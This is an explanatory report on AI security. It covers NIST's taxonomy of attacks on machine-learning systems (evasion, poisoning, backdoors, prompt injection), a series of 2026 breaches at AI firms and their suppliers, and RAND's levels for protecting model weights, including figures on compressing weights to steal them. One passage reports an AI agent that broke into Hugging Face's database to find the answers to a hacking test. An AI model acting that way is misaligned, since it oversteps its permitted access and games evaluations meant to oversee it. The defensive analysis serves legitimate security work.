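# Security of AI systems against unauthorised access and data breaches, and the resilience of fraud detection models under cyber-attack

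## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be secure?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A bank that wants to stop card fraud can give a training program several million past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. The program produces a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers that scores each new payment for how likely it is to be fraud. The learned numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Securing such a system involves the same work as securing any other software, such as keeping intruders off the servers, but it also requires defending against attackers who exploit what the model has learned without breaking into anything.

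*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report, numbered AI 100-2, as voluntary guidance.

### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed model depends on several things that an outsider might reach, starting with its training data. A bank collects its own payment records, but the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on data they control much less tightly. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a public dataset may be only a list of links to other people's servers, so an attacker may be able to buy some of those web domains and replace the content. The training code is also exposed because it often relies on open-source libraries. Someone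 who can alter one of them, even the random-number generator, can alter the model.

Training produces a file of weights, which someone can copy or replace like any other file. Many organisations start from weights that another firm trained, so they inherit whatever that firm, or anyone who tampered with its files, put into them. The model has to answer queries to be useful, so a bank runs its fraud detector behind a service that receives a payment and returns a score. The service usually has access to other data or tools as well. A fraud detector looks up the customer's past payments, while an assistant built on a language model may read a company's documents, browse the web or run commands. Those with access to the system include engineers, contractors, the cloud provider and the vendor that supplied the model.

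A system's attack surface consists of all the points at which an outsider can reach or influence it. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide issued in December 2025, defines "AI systems" very broadly. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the term includes the organisations that use AI, along with their applications and infrastructure. A bank cannot close a fraud detector's payment inputs to attackers, because the detector has to judge payments from anyone who holds a card number, including thieves.

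### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually describe security in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can access the information in a system. Integrity means that the system and its data serve their intended purpose and nobody has redirected them to another. Availability means that legitimate users get timely and reliable service.

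Confidentiality fails if a fraud ring pays an employee for a copy of the detector's weights. The ring can then test payments in private until it finds some that score low. Integrity fails when a fraudster shapes a purchase on a stolen card so that the model passes it as ordinary. This changes nothing in the bank's files and would set off no alarm on the servers. Availability fails if somebody sends so many computationally heavy queries that scores arrive late, and the bank has to choose between delaying honest customers at the till and letting payments through unscored.

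NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines a secure system as one that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability "through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and ...". The word "use" matters because a fraudster at the till has the same access as any other customer, so access controls alone would not stop them.

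Vassilev and colleagues keep the three properties but, as is usual in their field, write "privacy" where a security engineer would write "confidentiality". They use the term for the exposure of both confidential details of the model, such as its weights, and private information about the people in its training data. For systems that generate content, they add a further harm, misuse, in which an attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the output.

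### How NIST classifies attacks

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues first divides systems into predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a fraud detector does. Generative AI produces new content such as text or images. Within each type, the taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

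An attack's stage is either training or deployment. During training, an attacker who controls some of the data, labels, weights or code can corrupt the model. During deployment, an attacker can choose inputs that the model will misclassify, or send queries that reveal information about the model and its data. The attacker's goal is to cause one or more of the harms described above.

The report lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use and the source code. Another is query access, the ability to send inputs and see the answers. The last, "label limit", is a restriction, since the attacker can add examples to the training set but cannot choose their labels. The list for generative systems is shorter but includes one new capability, resource control, which is the ability to change documents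 or web pages that the model will read while it works.

The table gives the main classes of attack in the taxonomy.

| Attack | Type of system | What the attacker needs | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: choosing inputs that a trained model misclassifies | Predictive | Control of inputs at the time of use, often with query access | Integrity |
| Data poisoning: corrupting a model through its training data | Both | Control of part of the training data | Mainly availability and integrity |
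| Backdoor poisoning: planting a trigger that later sets off a chosen behaviour | Both | Control of training data and of later inputs, or of source code | Integrity; in generative systems also privacy |
| Model poisoning: tampering with the weights themselves | Both | Control of the model, for example as its supplier | Mainly availability and integrity |
| Energy-latency attack: inputs that make the model slow and costly to run | Predictive | Query access | Availability |
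| Model extraction: building a copy of a model from its answers | Both | Query access | Privacy (of the model) |
| Membership inference: working out whether a record was in the training data | Both | Query access | Privacy (of people in the data) |
| Data reconstruction or extraction: recovering training records | Both | Query access | Privacy (of people in the data) |
| Direct prompt injection: a user's text that overrides the developer's instructions | Generative | Query access | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
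| Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in material that the model takes in | Generative | Control of documents or web pages | Availability, integrity, privacy |

Half of these attacks need only query access, which many services sell to anyone with an account. How much an attacker can do with that access depends partly on what the service returns, since a detailed score reveals more than a yes or no.

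Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and its architecture (the internal layout of the model). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's answers to queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or may know which features the model uses. A feature is a quantity calculated from the raw record, such as the number of payments in the last hour. Vassilev and colleagues name finance as one of the fields where knowledge of features matters, because a separate step computes the features before the model is trained.

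White-box attacks assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and researchers study them mainly to test defences against the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical, and keeping a model secret gives only limited protection against them. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a surrogate model to stand in for the target, develop an attack using full knowledge of the surrogate, and then use that attack on the target. Many real attackers use simpler methods. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues take from Apruzzese and colleagues, researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had disguised with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

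The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is now somewhat old. NIST published a first version in January 2024 and finalised the current one in March 2025, with a restructured part on generative AI and a new index of attacks. NIST then planned to update the report every year, but in mid-November 2026 its page for the report still listed the March 2025 edition, with a corrected file from April 2025 and a June 2025 notice of an error in the index. The Cyber AI Profile is also unfinished. NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile*, because the Trump administration writes "super intelligence" for AI, and was still reviewing comments on the draft in mid-November. The taxonomy's age probably matters least for fraud detectors and most for agents, which are language models that act through tools. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as still in its early stages.

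### Intrusions and attacks on learned behaviour

AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers attacks on learned behaviour. It deliberately leaves ordinary intrusions, such as stealing a password or finding an unprotected database, to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. One of the attacks it describes required no access to the target's servers. The target was ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefit. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

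A defender has to handle both intrusions and attacks made through the model's inputs and outputs, because either can lead to the same loss. An attacker who wants a bank's model can steal the file or try to rebuild the model from its answers, and securing the server against intrusion doesn't prevent the second. Each kind of attack can also enable the other. An attacker who steals the weights goes from black-box to white-box access, and a hidden instruction in a web page can cause an intrusion by leading an agent to run the attacker's code in its operating environment.

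In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and research met at a NIST workshop on incidents involving AI. They found that monitoring networks, devices and log-ins may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A programmer can often patch a software flaw in one place, but a weakness in learned behaviour has no faulty line of code behind it, so the owner may have to retrain the model or put other checks around it. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that managing the security of AI systems will require combining methods from adversarial machine learning and secure software development.

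### Security, robustness and resilience

NIST distinguishes between robustness, resilience and security, though people use the words almost interchangeably. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance across a variety of circumstances, whether or not anyone is attacking. For example, a robust detector still catches fraud in the week before Christmas, when honest customers shop in unusual ways. Resilience is the ability to withstand an unexpected adverse event, degrade gracefully where necessary and return to normal afterwards. If the scoring service fails and the bank relies on a few fixed rules and a team of reviewers until it restores the service, the system as a whole has been resilient even though the model was unavailable. Security includes resilience, along with measures to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks.

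A fraud detector can be robust but insecure if its accuracy holds up as spending changes with the seasons but its weights are stored in a folder anyone can access. However, Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks, and "adversarial robustness" in a paper refers to how a model handles hostile inputs, not seasonal changes.

A system that is secure in any of these senses can still do harm. A well-defended detector may block the cards of honest customers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to write guidance on AI incidents and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

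### Security without proofs

Vassilev and colleagues state that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs. They contrast this with cryptography, where designers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. "Information-theoretic" means secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and most everyday encryption doesn't meet that standard either, because it depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve fast enough. The contrast still holds, since most defences in machine learning lack even a conditional proof.

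People adopt defences for machine-learning systems because they appear to work in experiments, but many have later failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), and how Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences by designing attacks for each one. Theory also limits what defences can achieve. According to one result that Vassilev and colleagues cite, if a language model has any probability of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it.

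Randomised smoothing is a partial exception. It takes a model's most likely answer over many noisy versions of an input. For some inputs, this guarantees that the answer stays the same for every altered input within a fixed straight-line (ℓ₂) distance of the original. But a fraudster who can choose the amount, the shop and the hour need not keep the changes small.

When a vendor calls a fraud model "secure", it means at best that the vendor tried certain attacks before a certain date and the model withstood them. A buyer learns more from the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It also matters who carried out the attacks, and whether they knew how the defence worked and targeted it. Any figure for resistance to attack should appear with one for accuracy on normal payments, because adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, usually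 reduces accuracy somewhat. Vassilev and colleagues find that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that papers routinely rest on different assumptions, so two vendors' figures may not be comparable. Protection against one attack also doesn't ensure protection against another. For example, differential privacy limits how much an attacker can learn about any single training record, but it gives no guarantee against someone copying the model.

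Testing is still worth paying for because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack cost more than most attackers will spend. Fraudsters want money, so this may be a large part of what a bank needs. But the buyer should decide in advance what happens when the model fails. The contract can set how soon the vendor must report an incident, and ExecutiveGov lists stronger terms on this among the needs that the NIST workshop identified. The bank can also set limits that apply regardless of the model's score, such as a cap on the size of a payment that goes through without review.

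## How do intruders get into AI systems, and what do they take?

The AI companies that disclosed breaches in 2026 mostly lost data in the same ways that banks and hospitals do. Staff left files where anyone could download them, criminals put malicious code into a shared software package, and outsiders used a contractor's access. Thieves also used stolen credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity. Some of what they reached was of a newer kind, including people's conversations with AI assistants, unfinished models, and the use of a model that its developer had withheld from the public.

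### Files left open

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, exposed its own files twice within a week in March 2026 without anyone breaking in. The first exposure came from a wrong setting in its content management system, the software used to prepare pages for its website. According to BeyondMachines, the error exposed about 3,000 unpublished items on 26 March, along with draft blog posts and details of an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. Fortune (2026) obtained a draft that described a new tier of models, larger and more capable than Opus, the top Anthropic tier then on sale.

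A few days later Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Companies usually scramble a commercial product's code before releasing it, but this version included a source map, a file that lets a reader recover the original code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The exposed code ran to more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*, and other users had copied it more than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down.

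Anthropic blamed both exposures on human error. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, it said the code release had revealed no sensitive customer data or credentials and was "not a security breach". That is fair in that nobody broke in, but competitors could still read confidential code, and removing the package did not remove the copies. BeyondMachines also mentions an analysis by outside developers that found a similar file in a February 2025 version of Claude Code. If they are right, Anthropic had made the same mistake a year earlier and had not changed its release process enough to catch it. The damage was limited because the code belonged to the program that connects Claude to a programmer's computer, and the package did not contain Claude's weights.

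### A compromised software package

Almost every program relies on packages that other people wrote, and many organisations install new versions with little or no checking. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code inside every organisation that installs it. Security engineers call this a software supply-chain attack.

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many AI models. Developers download it millions of times a day, according to the security news site teiss. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The versions stole credentials and opened a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to return, according to *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. The attacker was a group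 called TeamPCP, according to the entry.

BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* traces the attack to TeamPCP's earlier compromise of Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their software for security flaws. Through Trivy, the group obtained the token that allowed LiteLLM's maintainers to publish on PyPI. TechInformed, citing the security company Datadog, dates the Trivy compromise to 19 March, the LiteLLM compromise to 24 March and the compromise of a third project, Telnyx, to 27 March.

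The malicious code reached organisations including Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Mercor confirmed the incident and hired outside investigators. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then put up for auction what it said were four terabytes of Mercor's data. The gang's samples seemed to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

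It is unclear how much Lapsus$ took. Nobody has independently verified the extent or authenticity of the data, according to teiss, and TechInformed reports that Mercor would not say whether the gang's claims were related to the incident. Reports that the thieves also took customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed when Fortune wrote about them. Meta still paused its contracts with Mercor, and people whose personal information had leaked filed several class actions, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A supplier like Mercor is an attractive target because it works for several competing AI developers, so one intrusion may expose confidential material from all of them.

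Attackers spread malicious code through software packages again on 11 May. Aikido Security, a security company, discovered malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. One was the official Python package of Mistral, a French AI developer, and its malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded it. LiteLLM can also send requests to Mistral's models, but it was not affected this time. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that its code contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads Mistral's package.

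### A contractor's or supplier's access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that its open files had revealed in March. Anthropic considered the model so capable at cyberattacks that it restricted access to a small number of companies. A handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

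One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access to its services, but the group still had to find the model. Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that members guessed its location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor. Tom's Hardware adds that this information included the naming formats of previous models. If these accounts are right, the group reached the restricted model in April partly because of earlier breaches outside Anthropic, which began with the compromise of a security scanner in March and spread through LiteLLM to Mercor.

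The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, so any monitoring of the contractor's environment had not stopped it. Anthropic said the next day that it was investigating. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the company had found no evidence of activity outside its suppliers' systems or of any effect on its own. The group had gained the use of Mythos, which is less serious than obtaining its weights, because Anthropic can cut off an account once it finds it but could not recall a stolen copy of the weights.

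A breach at a supplier can also expose an AI company's customers, even if the supplier has no access to the company's models. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website for its API, through which other companies' programs send requests to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025 an intruder entered Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset of names, email addresses and approximate locations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users* reports that Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the dataset on 25 November and that OpenAI announced the theft a day later. OpenAI said the intruder had taken no prompts, passwords or keys.

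The dataset was still useful to a criminal because it identified people who were likely to hold keys to OpenAI's models. OpenAI warned them to expect convincing phishing emails, which trick the reader into handing over a password. It also stopped using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for all its suppliers.

### Stolen tokens and secrets

Programs identify themselves to each other with tokens or keys, which are long strings of characters that work like passwords. A system usually lets in anyone who presents a valid one. In 2025 attackers stole tokens connected to Drift, a chat tool that businesses link to their customer databases. Trend Micro, which sells security products, estimates that the theft affected more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. The attackers also collected keys to OpenAI's API.

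The largest chain of such thefts in 2026 began at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models (those with published weights) for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* reports that they belonged to an employee.

Fireworks' account of the damage grew over the following month. It first said that the intruder had accessed secrets (stored keys and passwords) that customers used when testing models, and that there was no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* compares this with the update of 9 November, in which Fireworks added account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". Cybernews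 says the loss included customers' model weights. An incomplete model may be of little use to a thief, but Fireworks did not say how far training had progressed. Fireworks also said that it stores no payment card numbers and had found no effect on its main service for running models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

A second breach followed within weeks. On 23 October attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to run their own programs on the machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the attackers accessed tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks hired investigators from Palo Alto Networks, informed the police and replaced the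 compromised credentials. It also removed access rights that staff did not need and made it harder to create new credentials.

Fireworks contacted the ride-hailing company Uber on 9 October. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to the data it kept with Fireworks, but they did not go off because the thieves were using Fireworks' own credentials, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. The thieves took names, addresses, dates of birth and driving-licence numbers. Uber notified 149,346 people and cut its data connections with Fireworks. Criminals can use such details to open accounts in someone else's name, so a theft from an AI supplier can lead to fraud against a bank.

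Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks partly to sort the questions people asked its AI assistant. Fireworks alerted Notion to the intrusion on 2 November, and Notion's developers at first believed the intruders had reached only artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have taken real customer data, and Notion began telling customers on 9 November. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders took chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most transcripts contained no author's name or workspace number. However, UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* notes that they kept everything users had typed, including any passwords pasted into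 a chat.

**Cursor.** At Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, old transcripts did give the thieves a way further in. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies shared. The key allowed its holder to read files but not to change them. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what happened after the thieves got it:

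1. They copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some of the records contained working credentials in plain text.
2. They used those credentials to enter other tools that Cursor relied on. There they found archived code, some customer-support data and more credentials.
3. On 29 October they used one of the stolen credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor's users download add-ons.

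The extension stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to install a backdoor on their computers, but CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that Cursor believes a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor had spotted unusual activity earlier and cancelled the key it had given Fireworks. By then the thieves already had a credential that could publish extensions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Cursor later rebuilt the marketplace and moved its work away from Fireworks. It published a full account after several weeks of investigation, according to Rojas (2026) in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*.

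Fireworks blames the first breach on a criminal group that wanted to sell access to large language models, though Bot Mutiny notes that this is the company's own claim. These models are expensive to run, so a thief with somebody else's key can resell access while the owner pays the bill. Google's security researchers call this LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and of up to $1 million in total at some organisations. TechRadar suggests that the thieves were after the tokens and that Uber's driver records were a bonus.

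Intruders can be AI agents as well as people. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other developers, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had reached some of the company's internal datasets and several service credentials. It reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agent was running on OpenAI's own models, which had entered Hugging Face's production database to look for the solutions to a test of their hacking ability.

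### How common are such breaches?

These cases cannot show how often intrusions happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed or unreported. Even the known ones are hard to count. A researcher could count the thefts through Fireworks as two incidents, one for each break-in, or could add Uber, Notion and Cursor as separate victims. The OECD's monitor has one entry for the malicious LiteLLM package and another, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), for its effect on Mercor and other firms. The OECD labels the summaries in both entries as AI-generated, so they are a weak basis for statistics.

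Companies also disagree about what to call a breach. Anthropic rejected the word for its leaked source code, and OpenAI said that the Mixpanel theft was not a breach of its own systems. Both statements are defensible, but if a survey asked the two companies whether they had suffered an AI breach, both might answer "no".

Early figures also tend to be too low. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers' license information in data breach* reported that the first state filings on the theft listed 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Those filings add up to 7,870 people, and days later the total was about 19 times as high. A count based on the company's first notice of the Fireworks breach would have included no stolen datasets.

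The public record probably also over-represents thefts of personal data. US states require companies to notify residents when thieves take details such as driving-licence numbers, and the Uber total became public through a filing in Oregon. A company that loses only an unfinished model may have no similar duty to disclose it, and has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has dealt with several cases of LLMjacking in 2026 across three regions, including some in financial services. These cases show that the crime is widespread, but not what share of companies it affects, because Mandiant sees only the organisations that call it in and Google sells security services.

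### What is peculiar to AI?

All four routes are ordinary. Criminals were stealing passwords and exploiting careless suppliers long before language models existed, and the group that reached Mythos also used well-known techniques, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Much of the defence is ordinary too. Network Security Magazine advises companies to limit what each supplier's key can access, monitor how the supplier uses it and replace it regularly. The routes specific to AI need no break-in, such as copying a model by querying it or getting an assistant to reveal private data.

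AI changes what thieves can gain through ordinary methods of attack. A thief can make money from a stolen language model key within hours. Assistants and coding agents also produce long transcripts, which companies keep for training or analysis. People put information into these transcripts that they would never store in a normal database. Cursor's read-only key would have done far less harm if the old session records had contained no passwords.

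Uber is probably the closest parallel for a bank. A bank may send payment records to an outside company that trains or runs its fraud detector, and an intruder in that company's systems could copy the customers' data without setting off any of the bank's own alarms. The same files might show which features the detector uses, and a fraudster could buy that information even if the model's weights were never stolen.

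## What protects model weights and data from an intruder?

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's restrictions. Developers who publish their weights accept this. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Theft puts a closed model in the same position.

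Weights are also awkward to protect for other reasons. The file for a leading language model may take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more. A computer has to decrypt it before the model can run, and a developer with millions of customers needs copies on many machines. The incentive to steal it is also large. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A thief would pay only to run the model, and running such a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

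### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and the experts helped score how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. It generally assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks.

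| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Access controls, log-in with a second factor, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, strong encryption, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies, no direct reading of the weights, approval by two people |
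| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Fully isolated networks or purpose-built hardware |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. RAND offers the levels as a guide and nobody issues certificates for them, so a claim that a company "is at SL3" is somebody's judgement. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a guarded data centre is little help if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

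### Where the leading laboratories stand

In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors". Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3 in its own policy, and it covers roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3. In its full report, Anthropic said it expected the first version of these measures to need fixing.

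The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the newspaper relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither was fully at SL3. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports OpenAI's reply that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

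Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI laboratories, gave a slightly higher estimate in an undated talk, *Security*. She put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. These accounts agree fairly well, though outsiders cannot check any of them. If Rosen is right, Anthropic was still short of SL3 nineteen months after it announced ASL-3. SL3 and ASL-3 differ in detail, so this would not prove that Anthropic had failed to meet ASL-3.

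### Controlling who can reach the weights

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires. Under RAND's SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits the output, 50 may work on them directly in an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Some of RAND's experts wanted a total in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

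Most staff can do their jobs through software that runs the model without giving them the weights file. That software needs careful design, because even a tool that returns a single weight can leak the whole model if someone runs it billions of times. Least privilege does not protect against the people who keep their access, or against an intruder who takes over one of their computers.

Requiring a second person's approval covers part of that gap. The system accepts an engineer's change to code that handles the weights only after a second person has checked it. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours, because an intruder who controlled two employees' computers could otherwise propose a change and approve it overnight. The control fails if the two people collude, the reviewer misses what the code does, or the system has an override that skips the review.

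Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. The system issues a token that expires after minutes or hours and checks the holder's identity again before it issues another. If the passwords and keys in Cursor's old session records had expired, the thieves could not have used them. But an intruder who still has access to an employee's machine can wait and steal the next token.

These controls apply only to copies that the security team knows about, so RAND wants the weights kept in a small number of centrally managed places. A company can reduce that number only so far, because training, research and customer service may each need a copy, and customer service has to run on many machines.

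Logs record who used the weights and when. An intruder with administrator rights will try to delete the entries, so SL2 requires storage that accepts new entries but no edits. SL4 also protects the logs in hardware, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. A log only helps if someone reads it in time and recognises the theft, which is hard when the thief has valid credentials. RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, but says many experts consider them ineffective.

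### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption at rest scrambles the weights while they are in storage. If the keys are kept in a separate system, someone who steals a disk or finds a forgotten backup gets nothing usable. But once the server decrypts the weights to answer a question, an intruder who controls the server can read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during use. It relies on a chip with a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. Even the machine's administrators are shut out. RAND's version for SL4 works as follows:

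1. The chip creates an encryption key inside the sealed area and keeps it there.
2. The owner stores the weights encrypted under that key, so a copy of the file is useless elsewhere.
3. The chip runs only code that the owner has specified in advance, audited and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. It still had gaps two years later, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force. The draft reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of their isolation, and that manufacturers do not claim to withstand physical attacks. Current products also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations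 to get data out. Nor does the technique protect against someone who copies the model by querying it, because a protected chip still returns the model's answers.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Most of these controls would suit any valuable file, but limits on outgoing traffic work because weights are so large. Transferring a terabyte takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. The lower limit gives defenders more time to notice the theft, though it doesn't prevent it. If they have a 5% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, the thief finishes unseen about 99% of the time at the higher speed and 55% of the time at the lower one. A token that expires after eight hours would remain valid throughout the fast transfer but not the slow one.

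Thieves can compress a model's weights before copying them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a company compressing its own model needs the result to run well immediately, whereas a thief can repair the damage later with extra training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of about 16, then retrained it on roughly 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. They estimate that attackers could compress models by a factor of 100. Larger models seem easier to compress, but for the largest one they studied, with 70 billion weights, they inferred this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals.

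The table applies those ratios to a terabyte of weights. The last column uses RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data equal to no more than 5% of the weights' size to leave a protected installation in a year.

| Data to move | At 100 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| 62.5 GB, compressed 16 times | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 15 months |
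| 10 GB, compressed 100 times | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 10 weeks |

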